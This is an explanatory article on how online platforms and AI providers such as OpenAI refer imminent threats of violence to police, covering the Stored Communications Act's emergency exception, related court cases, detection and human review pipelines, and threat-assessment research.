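# How online platforms and AI providers refer imminent threats of violence to police

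## What is a police referral, and how does it differ from a police demand for data?

A police referral is a report that a provider makes to police on its own initiative after seeing something a user wrote on its service. A provider is a company that runs an online platform or an AI service and holds its users' messages. Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that he has bought a rifle, names a school in his town, and writes that he will go there on Friday. If the provider's staff read those messages and call the police without being asked by an officer or ordered by a court, they have made a referral.

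Police might also obtain the same lines by asking the provider for them or by compelling the provider to hand them over. US law provides four routes in all, which differ in who starts the process, who decides, and whether a judge is involved.

| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | Is a judge involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The provider | The provider's staff | No |
| Answer to an emergency request | Police | The provider's staff | No |
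| Compelled disclosure | Police or prosecutors | A judge, for a warrant or court order; an agency or grand jury, for most subpoenas | Yes for a warrant or court order; usually not beforehand for a subpoena |
| Report that a statute requires (apparent child sexual abuse material) | The provider, once it knows of the material | Congress, in advance; staff judge only whether the material fits the law | No |

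### The four routes

The Stored Communications Act, a US law of 1986, forbids providers to share their users' stored communications, with some exceptions, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). A referral of the man with the rifle would rest on the emergency exception in section 2702 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It allows a provider to disclose communications to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the danger leaves no time for delay. Disclosure is optional, so a provider that reads the message about the rifle and does nothing has not broken this rule.

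Now suppose that the man's sister has seen the rifle and phoned the police, who don't know what he has been typing. They can send the provider an emergency request, which is a request for user data without a warrant on the ground that someone's life or safety is in danger. The same exception lets the provider answer, again without review by a judge. But the provider's staff now have to assess someone else's account of events and check that the person asking is a police officer. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, asks the officer for a name and contact details, a description of the emergency, the reason there is no time for ordinary legal process, the data and the period in question, and an explanation of how the data would avert the harm. The company then decides case by case. The term "emergency disclosure" covers both the referral and the answer to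 an emergency request, because in both the provider releases user data under the emergency exception.

Compelled disclosure is the release of user data required by a warrant, court order or subpoena. For example, police might arrest the man on Thursday, and prosecutors might then want the conversation as evidence. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets a different standard for each instrument. To get a warrant, investigators must show a judge probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe that the data will contain evidence of a crime. To get a court order, they need only specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the data is relevant to an ongoing investigation. A subpoena usually doesn't need a judge's advance approval, and it is enough to get basic account information, such as the user's name, address, times of use and means of payment.

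The kind of legal demand police need depends mostly on whether they want the words a user wrote. In the Stanford lecture *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*, Pfefferkorn (2026) distinguishes the content of a message, meaning what it conveys, from information about the message, such as the sender's network address. She quotes a March 2026 paper by Salgado and Pell, which argues that a prompt typed into an AI service counts as content under the Act. On that reading, police need a warrant for the sentence about the rifle but only a subpoena for the name on the account. OpenAI's policy makes the same distinction. The Act still allows police to use a weaker demand than a warrant for some messages more than 180 days old, a rule that reflects how people used the internet in 1986.

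Police usually make this kind of demand after other evidence has led them to suspect someone. In a stalking case that Pfefferkorn describes, the FBI searched the suspect's home, found searches for the chatbot Grok in the browser history of a seized laptop, and only then served a warrant on xAI, the company that makes Grok. In a referral, the provider contacts police first, and they may never have heard of the person before. Police can also demand data without knowing whose it is. In another case Pfefferkorn discusses, investigators looking for the operator of child-abuse websites used a warrant to ask OpenAI for the account behind two specific prompts. They still had to set out their grounds in an affidavit before they got anything, whereas nobody outside the company checks the grounds for a referral before it is made.

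A police demand can also follow a referral. The emergency exception covers communications that relate to the emergency, so police who receive a referral and want the man's older conversations will generally need a warrant for them.

Congress has made it mandatory, rather than voluntary, for providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a provider with actual knowledge of such material to report it, as soon as reasonably possible, to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that makes the reports available to police. The law does not require providers to monitor users or scan their messages. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and raised the fines. Under the current U.S. Code, a large provider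 that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

The duty to report under this law covers only offenses that appear to have happened already. If the facts suggest that someone is planning such an offense, or that one is imminent, the provider "may" report it but does not have to. This is relevant to threats of violence because even in the field where Congress has been strictest with providers, it lets them decide whether to report a possible future crime.

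The routes differ greatly in volume. Shehan (2026), testifying to the Senate for NCMEC, said the center received more than 21.3 million reports in 2025. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports, 620 government requests for account data without content, 146 requests for content, and 28 emergency requests. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the next three months, but points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Even so, the referrals in that quarter outnumber the content and emergency requests of the previous six months combined. Unless that quarter was unusual, police now learn what someone typed into ChatGPT more often because OpenAI volunteers it than because they asked for it.

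Of the ways user data reaches police, referrals are the hardest to examine from outside. A warrant leaves an application and a judge's signature in a court file, even if the file stays sealed for a while. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a study of how chatbot conversations leave the user's control, Christakis (2026) distinguishes referral by the provider from compulsion by the state. He finds that the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public.

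### From flag to police response

A referral goes through five stages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the first four fairly well. First, automated systems flag a conversation that may break the provider's rules or point to danger. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. If a case meets the provider's test for referral, staff hand it over to a law enforcement agency. The police then decide for themselves how to respond, perhaps with a phone call, a visit or an arrest.

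The company's staff, not the chatbot, decide whether to call the police. OpenAI lists reasoning models among the tools that flag conversations, but a flag only sends the conversation to a person for review. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, seems to work the same way. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, counts two conversations that the company, not the model, reported to police within six weeks. A chatbot's own answer to "will you report me?" is therefore poor evidence of what will happen, because the people who decide are not in the conversation.

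Most cases never reach the police. OpenAI describes most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, as a matter between the company and the user. Some users are therefore banned for messages that staff judged not serious enough to refer to the police. Most of the controversy is about the line between a ban and a referral.

### The threshold and its two errors

The threshold is the test a case must meet before a provider contacts police. OpenAI's test is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Imminent means the harm is expected to happen soon, and credible means the threat is judged likely to reflect real intent and some ability to act. Providers differ on how soon the harm must be expected and how much evidence they require.

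The man with the rifle is an easy case on both counts, provided that staff believe him. Friday is four days away, and he says that he has the weapon. Without the date, the threat may be just as serious, but staff have much less reason to call it imminent. If the same lines belong to a character in a short story that the user is drafting, the date is still there and the credibility mostly is not. (Mostly, because someone could present a real plan as fiction, and staff know that.)

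Users seldom state a target, a means and a time in one message. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible because a user may mention none of the three and still pose an imminent and credible risk. In a letter to Canada's AI minister in early 2026, OpenAI wrote that mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts had helped it refine its threshold for referring a conversation, and that such experts now help with difficult cases. This approach is sensible, but the threshold depends on judgment, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same conversation.

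Referrals can go wrong in two ways. A missed threat is a case in which a provider saw signs of an attack but did not report them, and the attack followed. The term excludes failures of detection, where nobody at the company noticed any signs. A mistaken referral is a referral of someone who, judging by what is later known, posed no real danger. Staff may have made a reasonable decision based on the words they saw, even if the person was venting, joking or writing a novel.

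A provider can miss fewer threats by lowering its threshold for referral, but it will then make more mistaken referrals. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 conversations a year reach escalation, and that ten of the users would go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, staff refer 20 people, including six of the ten, which leaves four missed threats and 14 mistaken referrals. With a lower threshold, staff refer 200 people, including nine of the ten, which leaves one missed threat and 191 mistaken referrals. Staff have identified three more attackers, but they have also referred to police 177 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

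Real figures could be better or worse than these, but it is hard to refer more attackers without also referring more harmless people. Attackers are rare, and much of what they write before an attack resembles what angry, frightened or imaginative people write. The clearest cases meet even a strict threshold, so lowering it adds cases with weaker signs, most of which involve harmless people.

Reducing both errors together requires telling the two groups apart more reliably, with more context or more expertise. Human review and the outside experts serve this purpose. However, to get more context, staff must read more of what people wrote in the belief that no one was reading.

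A missed threat harms the victims of an attack, while a mistaken referral harms the person reported and takes up limited police time. Child-safety reporting already has this problem on a large scale. According to The Washington Times (2026), missed cases hurt victims, and false positives overwhelm investigators, who waste resources on bogus leads.

Missed threats are also more likely to be discovered than mistaken referrals. After an attack, investigators and reporters go through the attacker's accounts, so a missed threat tends to come out. A mistaken referral may end with a short police visit that the person has good reason not to mention. And if the police visit the man with the rifle on Wednesday and no shooting happens on Friday, it may be impossible to tell whether they prevented one or frightened someone who would never have attacked anyone.

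## What does US law let a provider tell police without a warrant?

The ban on disclosure in section 2702(a) of the Stored Communications Act covers companies that offer the public a way to send messages or to store and process data. Under the text FindLaw reproduces as of January 2024, such a company may not "knowingly divulge" the contents of stored communications to anyone, including police. Account records, such as a user's name and login times, get weaker protection because the company may give them to a private person, though it may not volunteer them to a government body.

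The ban covers paraphrases as well as quotations. The Act defines contents to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual*, an archived handbook for prosecutors. An employee who tells police that a user plans to shoot people at a school on Friday has therefore probably divulged contents, even if she doesn't quote the chat.

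The ban does not apply to services closed to the public. The manual describes a suit against the petroleum company UOP, which had given a newspaper the emails that outside consultants left on its network. The consultants' firm lost because UOP did not offer email to the public. By the same reasoning, a hospital that runs its own chatbot for its staff could report an employee's conversation without needing an exception in the Act.

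### The emergency exception, phrase by phrase

Assuming for now that the Act covers chatbots, a provider that wants to report the man with the rifle will rely on section 2702(b)(8), the emergency exception for messages. Section 2702(c)(4) applies the same test to account records, so the provider can also tell police who wrote the messages. Both provisions use the word "may", so they permit disclosure but don't require it. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a law student's article, Van Dort (2026) finds nothing elsewhere in US law that requires providers to report credible, serious threats.

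The provider must believe "in good faith" that there is an emergency, but the belief doesn't have to be correct. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and courts have had to decide whether it requires an honest belief, a reasonable one, or both.

Section 2702 doesn't define "emergency" either, but it requires the emergency to involve "danger of death or serious physical injury". A plan to rob an empty warehouse or leak someone's photographs doesn't qualify, even if the provider is certain the user will carry it out. The danger may be to "any person", including the user, so the exception covers a suicide threat as well as a planned shooting. OpenAI's test for referrals, described earlier, by contrast concerns harm to others.

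The provider must also believe that the emergency requires disclosure "without delay". This urgency requirement applies to the disclosure rather than the attack, and the exception does not contain the word "imminent", which OpenAI uses in its threshold. Suppose the man had written that he would go to the school "before the summer", and was leaving home tomorrow and getting rid of his phone. The attack might be two months away, but police would have one day to find him easily. Staff who believed him could reasonably conclude that they should not wait, even if they hesitated to call the attack imminent.

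Two months should be plenty of time to get a warrant when police already suspect the man and ask for his data. In a referral, police usually can't apply for a warrant because they don't know there is anything to look for, and the attack could happen before they get one.

Finally, the provider may disclose only "communications relating to the emergency". The messages about the rifle, the school and Friday plainly qualify. A conversation from last year about his divorce might qualify if it helps to explain the threat, but his tax questions do not. The Act contains no procedure for staff to follow in deciding which messages relate to the emergency.

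### How the word "immediate" left the law

The emergency exception was once stricter. Congress added it to section 2702 in 2001 and has rewritten it twice since. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18* record the changes. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Contents* has the 2001 wording, and Justia's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2002) has the text after the first rewrite.

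| Year of change | Test for messages | Who may receive messages | Test for account records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Provider "reasonably believes" there is "immediate danger" | A law enforcement agency | Provider "reasonably believes" there is "immediate danger" |
| 2002 | Provider believes "in good faith" there is "danger" | A "Federal, State, or local governmental entity" | No change |
| 2006 | No change | A "governmental entity" | Provider believes "in good faith" there is "danger" |

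The 2002 change lowered the threshold for disclosing messages. Congress dropped "immediate", which allowed providers to report a danger that was still some way off, as long as the disclosure itself could not wait. It also replaced "reasonably believes" with "in good faith, believes", which seemed to excuse a provider whose belief was honest but poorly founded. This second change may have made less difference than the wording suggests, because at least one federal appeals court has since interpreted good faith to require a reasonable belief. Congress also widened the permitted recipients from law enforcement agencies to government bodies in general, including public health departments.

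For more than three years Congress left the test for account records unchanged. During that time, a provider could show police a threatening message if it believed in good faith that there was a danger, but could give them the writer's name only if it reasonably believed the danger was immediate. This was odd because names are normally less sensitive than messages, and a threat is not much use to police without a name. The 2006 amendment removed the mismatch. It also struck out "Federal, State, or local". Because of a definition elsewhere in the Act, that deletion probably doesn't allow disclosure to foreign governments, although it may seem to.

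A provider that waits for imminent harm is therefore applying its own standard, which is stricter than the one Congress has set for messages since 2002. A strict standard may be justified, since a lower one would produce more mistaken referrals. But a company that declines to report a serious threat because the attack isn't close enough can't attribute that decision to the wording of section 2702(b)(8).

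### What protects a provider that makes a mistake

Section 2707(a) lets a user sue a provider that breaks the Act, but two other provisions make such a suit hard to win. Section 2703(e) bars claims against a provider for disclosures that the Act authorizes. Section 2707(e) gives a provider a complete defense, including against claims under "any other law", if it relied in good faith on such an authorization.

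The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered these protections in a case about a house fire in Louisiana. In *Matthew Edward Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C*, Judge Elrod (2017) set out the facts as Alexander had alleged them. A couple discovered the fire at about 6:30 one morning in August 2014 and put it out themselves. They told a detective that they suspected Alexander, a former employee of the husband's company. At 3 p.m. the detective phoned Verizon, told its representative when the fire had been discovered, and said he needed to know where the suspect had been that day, not where he was now. On the form Verizon sent him, he ticked a box for danger of death or serious injury and wrote that someone had set fire to a house "with victims inside". Verizon then released Alexander's location data and the details of his calls and texts, starting three days before the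 fire.

Prosecutors charged Alexander with arson and attempted murder. A state judge threw out the phone records, finding no emergency that justified getting them without a warrant. Alexander then sued Verizon for $5 million, without a lawyer, and lost.

The appeals court decided that Verizon's conduct had been objectively reasonable, because a named officer had certified in writing that lives were in danger and Verizon had no duty to check. In the court's view, the detective's statements on the phone did not rule out an emergency. The court cited a 2012 case in Georgia, in which a court accepted a provider's good faith after police said that the suspect in a day-old double homicide was at large and dangerous.

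The Seventh and Tenth Circuits also use an objective test. The Ninth Circuit adds a subjective one, under which a provider loses the defense if it actually knew that the legal demand it obeyed was invalid. The Fifth Circuit noted that Verizon would have won under either test. The court justified its test partly by reasoning that fear of lawsuits would discourage providers from helping in emergencies.

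So one judge found that there had been no emergency, and an appeals court found that Verizon had reasonably believed in one. The two findings are compatible, because the detective knew more than Verizon did. But they show how much room for error the defense allows. The fire had been out for more than eight hours, and Verizon's representative had heard most of the facts that made the request doubtful. (The rule that a provider needn't verify an officer's statements is less comforting when the "officer" is an impostor.)

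How the case applies to referrals is less clear, because Verizon could point to an officer's signed statement, whereas a provider making a referral has only its own reading of what a user wrote. A court using the Fifth Circuit's test would presumably ask whether a reasonable company could have seen an emergency in the same messages, and notes from the company's human review would be important evidence. A company that ignored obvious signs that an apparent threat was a scene from a screenplay would be in a weaker position than Verizon was.

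Alexander did win on one point that might help a user whom a provider has reported by mistake. Verizon argued that he had to show bad faith, but the Fifth Circuit held that a user has to show only that the provider knew it was divulging the user's information and did so deliberately. The Sixth Circuit also requires that the provider knew the facts that made the disclosure unauthorized. Even under the Fifth Circuit's rule, the user loses if the provider's belief was reasonable. The Act imposes no liability on a provider that stays silent and very little on one that reports someone by a reasonable mistake, so the legal pressure on where a provider sets its threshold for reporting has to come from elsewhere.

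### What Congress counts

The 2006 amendment also added Section 2702(d), which requires the Attorney General to report annually to the House and Senate Judiciary Committees. The report must give the number of accounts from which the Department of Justice received messages under the emergency exception, and summarize the basis for disclosure in cases that the department closed without criminal charges. Congress later required the report to also count the accounts from which the department received records other than messages.

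The summary of closed cases is the closest thing in the Act to a list of mistaken referrals, but it is a poor substitute because investigators may close a case without charges if the person was harmless, if they got him into hospital, or if they couldn't prove what he intended. The report also combines referrals with responses to emergency requests, so the total could rise because providers are volunteering more information or because federal agents are requesting more.

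The largest gap in section 2702(d) is that only the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, has to count the disclosures it receives. If a provider calls local police or another federal agency, the section does not require anyone to record the call. It also does not require providers to publish anything.

### Other exceptions a provider might use

Consent is the simplest alternative. Under section 2702(b)(3), a provider may disclose a message if either the sender or the recipient agrees. On a messaging platform, a person who receives a threat can agree to let the platform show it to police. A chatbot user has no human correspondent who could consent, and a user planning an attack is unlikely to.

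A provider may also disclose messages when necessary to protect its own "rights or property". This exception would probably cover a threat to burn down the provider's offices, but it does not cover a threat to a school, because it protects only the provider.

The third possibility, section 2702(b)(7), is older than the emergency exception and requires no emergency. It lets a provider give a law enforcement agency messages that the provider obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern the commission of a crime. A technician who comes across a murder plot while repairing an email account fits this description well. A company that runs software to find violent conversations and pays people to read the results would have more trouble calling its discovery inadvertent. Section 2702(c) also has no matching exception for account records, so a provider relying on inadvertence alone could give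 police the messages but not the account holder's name.

A planned referral program therefore relies almost entirely on the emergency exception. The exception permits disclosure only to a "governmental entity", so it does not let a provider show the messages to the person in danger. Under this exception, the provider may send the man's messages to the local police but not to the head of a private school that he has named.

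### Reports to police in other countries

The term "governmental entity" also creates a problem for disclosures to foreign police. Section 2711, reproduced in FindLaw's *Definitions for chapter*, defines it as a department or agency of the United States, a state, or a political subdivision such as a county, which excludes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* shows that Congress amended section 2711 in the same 2006 law that struck "Federal, State, or local" from the emergency exception. Read together, the two provisions permit disclosure to roughly the same recipients as before.

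If the man with the rifle were in Canada and the provider in California, the emergency exception would cover the danger, because "any person" includes Canadian schoolchildren, but it wouldn't cover sending his messages to Canadian police. The provider could apparently give them his name and address even without an emergency, because the ban on volunteering account records applies only to disclosures to a governmental entity, and Canadian police aren't one. The text therefore seems to give foreign police easier access to names than American police have, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended.

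The provider could instead send everything to the FBI and rely on it to alert Canada, with some delay. Another exception, section 2702(b)(9), permits disclosure to a foreign government under certain international agreements, but only in response to an order from that government. A provider that knows about the threat before the foreign police do therefore can't use it.

In practice, companies do contact foreign police. Van Dort recounts that OpenAI contacted local authorities about a suspect's ChatGPT account after the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She concludes that the company broke neither Canadian nor US law by not reporting the account earlier. OpenAI's emergency policy is not limited to US agencies, and an Irish subsidiary, operating under Irish law, serves its users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Users in other foreign countries mostly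 deal with the US company, and the definition in section 2711 remains an obstacle to the company sending their messages directly to their own police.

### Does the Act cover chatbots at all?

Congress wrote the Act in 1986 for two kinds of business. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive communications, as a phone company or email host does. A "remote computing service" offers the public computer storage or processing. If an AI provider is neither, section 2702 doesn't bind it, so it doesn't need the emergency exception.

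The case for coverage begins with the earlier argument that a prompt counts as content. Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado, who ran Google's law enforcement and information security work for 13 years, make that argument in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026). They hold that an electronic communication needs no second person to receive it. A prompt is data that a user uploads for processing, and they reason that Congress knew in 1986 that people would upload data for their own use, either to store it or to have a computer process it. Pfefferkorn quotes their passage about Congress in her Stanford lecture.

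In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn compares chatbots to websites. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that exchanges between a visitor and a website are electronic communications, even though the visitor is communicating with a machine. They have also treated search queries as contents. She sees no reason to treat prompts differently, and she counts the chatbot's replies as contents too.

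Pfefferkorn also looks at how the government behaves. When agents sought the account behind two ChatGPT prompts, an agent's affidavit cited the Act's rules for compelling disclosure, which suggests that he thought OpenAI was subject to them. Pfefferkorn cautions that he may have copied the wording from his usual template. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) also treats the Act as relevant to chatbot data, and observes that investigators already seem to be seeking warrants under it.

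*The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) treats the two definitions as central to the problem and examines how they apply to services that use AI. It also traces their role in other laws, including section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the CLOUD Act, which deals with access to data across borders. A court that narrowed the definitions to exclude chatbots might therefore change rules unrelated to chatbots.

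The doubts are strongest for conversations that the provider keeps after the chatbot has replied. An electronic communication service must protect messages in "electronic storage", which the Justice Department, in its manual, traditionally reads as temporary storage on the way to the recipient, plus the provider's backups. On that reading, a chat history isn't in electronic storage, because each message has already arrived, though the Ninth Circuit reads the term more broadly. Courts have also held, in a line of cases, that an ordinary commercial website uses a communication service but doesn't provide one. Amazon won on this point, and a court might see a chatbot company as another business that talks to its own customers.

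"Remote computing service" seems to fit a chatbot better, since a chatbot processes what users send it, but the ban protects only data that the provider holds "solely" to provide storage or processing, and only if the provider has no authority to access the contents for other services. Many technology companies use their customers' data for more than that. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fall outside the Act because they can access and use customers' information for their own business purposes.

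If that reasoning is right, the Act may also not cover an AI provider that trains its models on conversations. It might not cover a provider that reads conversations to look for threats either, unless a court treats safety review as part of the processing service. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) criticizes the ruling as a break with decades of settled understanding. The EFF, a digital rights group, has asked the California Supreme Court to overturn it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), lists it as pending in that court.

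The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* raises a separate doubt by explaining that the Act does not apply to government access to records held by a party to the communication. An email host carries messages between other people, but a chatbot company receives the user's message and generates the answer, so a court could decide that the company is a party to the communication. Pell and Salgado's reading supports the opposite conclusion, because they see the user as sending data to a processor for his own purposes.

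Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports that the panelists agreed many chatbots probably fall within both categories. They also conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the definitions are outdated. It is still safer for a provider to assume that the law covers its chatbots.

If the Act did not cover chatbots, an AI provider could volunteer conversations to police without believing that anyone was in danger. It could report a user for a burglary he had boasted about, or send his messages directly to police in Canada. The company's own promises might still prevent such disclosures. OpenAI's policy, for example, commits it to answering government requests only with valid legal process or in an emergency. Police would no longer need the warrant that the Act requires for most recent messages, unless the Fourth Amendment,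 which limits government searches, required one. Perkins Coie calls it an open question whether that amendment protects chatbot conversations, but the conference panelists argued that it does and that police must generally get a warrant.

A company outside the Act would also lose the defenses in sections 2703(e) and 2707(e), because they depend on an authorization in the Act. A user it reported by mistake couldn't sue under the Act, but if he sued for breach of contract or under a state privacy law, the company wouldn't have the defense that protected Verizon.

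## How does a message get from an automated flag to the police?

The Stored Communications Act sets conditions for giving a user's messages to police, but it leaves providers to decide how to look for threats, who should judge them and what to put in a report. OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety is the fullest published account of how a provider does this. It describes detection and review in some detail but barely mentions the handover to police. Evidence about the later steps comes mostly from what police, lawyers and reporters have said about a few cases that ended in arrest, and a referral that ended with a phone call may have gone quite differently.

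### Detection

OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its detection tools but doesn't explain how it combines them. The table shows how each generally works and also includes reports from other users, which matter a great deal on social platforms.

| Method | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Software looks for listed words, phrases or links | A known slogan, or the address of a banned site | Misspellings, slang and threats in ordinary words |
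| Hash-matching | Software computes a short code from a file and compares it with the codes of known files | Copies of a known image or video | Anything new, including nearly all typed threats |
| Classifier | A model that has learned from labeled examples scores how likely a text is to be, say, a violent threat | Threats in wording that nobody has listed | Intent that depends on something outside the passage |
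| Reasoning model | A language model works through a passage before giving a judgment | The difference between a plan, a joke and a story, if the passage shows it | Facts that aren't in the text, such as whether the user owns a gun |
| User report | Someone who sees a post tells the provider | Threats that only an acquaintance would recognize | Anything that nobody else sees |

A blocklist containing the word "rifle" would flag a message about a planned school shooting that used the word, but also messages from hunters and military historians. A classifier should be better at telling these apart, and a reasoning model better still. Reasoning models cost more to run, so a provider might screen every conversation with cheaper tools and use reasoning models only on the ones those tools flag. This is a guess about how OpenAI's system works, and the company has not confirmed it.

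A classifier gives a conversation a score, and someone must set the threshold at which that score raises a flag. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence (O'Leary, 2026). These thresholds are separate from the test for calling the police, but if a conversation scores too low to raise a flag, no reviewer will read it and apply that test.

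On social platforms, other people can see what a user posts and help identify someone at risk. AI providers mostly lack this help because a conversation with a chatbot usually has no other readers. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen (2017), then a Facebook vice president, described how the company looked for users at risk of suicide. Its software examined posts and the comments under them, where a friend asking "Are you ok?" was a useful signal. Friends could also report posts. The messages from the man with the rifle might alarm his sister, but she would have to pick up his phone to see them.

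### Signs spread over many conversations

Suppose the man never mentions the school, the rifle and Friday together. In March he asks which rifles an 18-year-old can buy. In April, in a separate conversation, he complains that the school ruined his life. In May he asks what time the school's first lesson starts. Software that scores each message alone is unlikely to flag any of them, since hunters also ask about rifles, former pupils complain about their schools and parents ask about timetables.

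To notice the pattern, a provider has to keep the old conversations, connect them and recognize that the combination matters. This requires monitoring everyone more closely. It also creates new false alarms, because some parents who hunt are also in a dispute with their child's school. The provider will still miss the pattern if the user has two accounts that it hasn't linked.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces a partial solution called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes that a specialized model writes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They allow ChatGPT to treat a question about school hours differently if the same user wrote about revenge last month.

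In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the work increased safe responses by 52% in harm-to-others cases that spanned several conversations. Within one long conversation, they increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

These tests measured how ChatGPT replies, not whether a person at OpenAI sees the conversation. OpenAI has not said that the summaries are used in referral decisions. If they were, their accuracy would need more scrutiny. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in the company's evaluations, which may be good enough for making a chatbot more cautious, but a police officer deciding whether to enter someone's home needs the original words.

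OpenAI also focuses on patterns of behavior more than isolated exchanges when it investigates scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, according to a company report covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. That approach suits investigations of organized groups that repeat the same activity through many accounts, but a lone attacker may write only a dozen relevant messages and may have no earlier attack to compare them with.

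### The first human review

OpenAI says the staff who read a flagged exchange also consider the surrounding conversation and any relevant behavior over time. They work in secure systems with limited access to information about the user. The company hasn't said whether these first reviewers can see the user's name, what languages they read, or how long a flag waits before someone opens it. That wait could decide the outcome when a user has threatened violence for the next day.

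Facebook used software to shorten that wait. Rosen wrote that it helped rank reports by urgency for the company's reviewers, who included a team with special training in suicide and self-harm. The reports it marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. This figure comes from suicide prevention, so it can't be applied to threats against other people, but a queue delays urgent reports in both cases.

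A reviewer who doesn't dismiss a flag can both ban the user and escalate the case, since the same conversation may break the rules and suggest a danger. O'Leary wrote that when OpenAI's systems detected the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell police. They banned the account but did not refer it to police.

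Banning a dangerous user is a weak safeguard, even though OpenAI also tries to remove the user's other accounts and prevent new ones. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. A banned user can also move to another provider, whose staff don't know about the earlier messages. If the first provider makes no referral, it may be unable to monitor the user while the danger remains.

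Some responses don't need a reviewer. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account over violence. Unlike OpenAI's staff, parents can check the child's bedroom, ask questions in person and lock up a gun.

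Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes a Florida arrest report involving Anthropic. According to the arrest report, the company's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, a human reviewed them, and law enforcement became involved. This is the same order as at OpenAI. Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

### The second review and threat assessment

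OpenAI investigates only a limited subset of cases in depth. It has not published the structured criteria that staff apply to these cases, but its description of them refers to the target, means and timing of an attack. These are standard concerns in behavioral threat assessment, a professional practice in which a team tries to judge whether someone is moving toward violence from what the person does as well as says.

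Much of threat assessment grew out of research at the US Secret Service. In *Assassination in the United States*, Fein and Vossekuil (1999) studied 83 people who had attacked or come close to attacking prominent Americans since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had made a direct threat to the target or to police beforehand. Threat assessors therefore distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Some people who intend to act never threaten anybody, and many threats come from people with no intention of acting.

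This distinction is awkward for a provider because software can find threats much more easily than intentions. One user types that he'll kill everyone in his office, then asks for help with his résumé. The more dangerous user may be one who makes no threat but politely asks when a particular office is busiest, which doors stay unlocked and how quickly police arrive.

Target, means and timing help an assessor tell how far a plan has developed. The man with the rifle has chosen a school, says he has a weapon and has picked a day. An assessor would also want to know whether he has visited the building, practiced shooting or said goodbye to anyone, and whether something in his life, such as a job or a close relative, might hold him back. A vague message can still be serious if the person's other behavior suggests preparation, which helps explain why OpenAI made its criteria flexible.

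Assessors also look for "leakage", which *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defines as communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. Leakage is common among attackers. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) found that 56% of 63 shooters had leaked their intent. An earlier study of 37 school attacks by the Secret Service and the US Department of Education found that in 81% of them, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning the attack.

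Whether a chatbot counts as a third party is debatable. A teenager who tells a friend about a plan may want to impress the friend or be stopped, while a user who tells ChatGPT may want advice, company or practical help. The older studies examined what attackers revealed to other people, so they can't show what messages to a chatbot mean.

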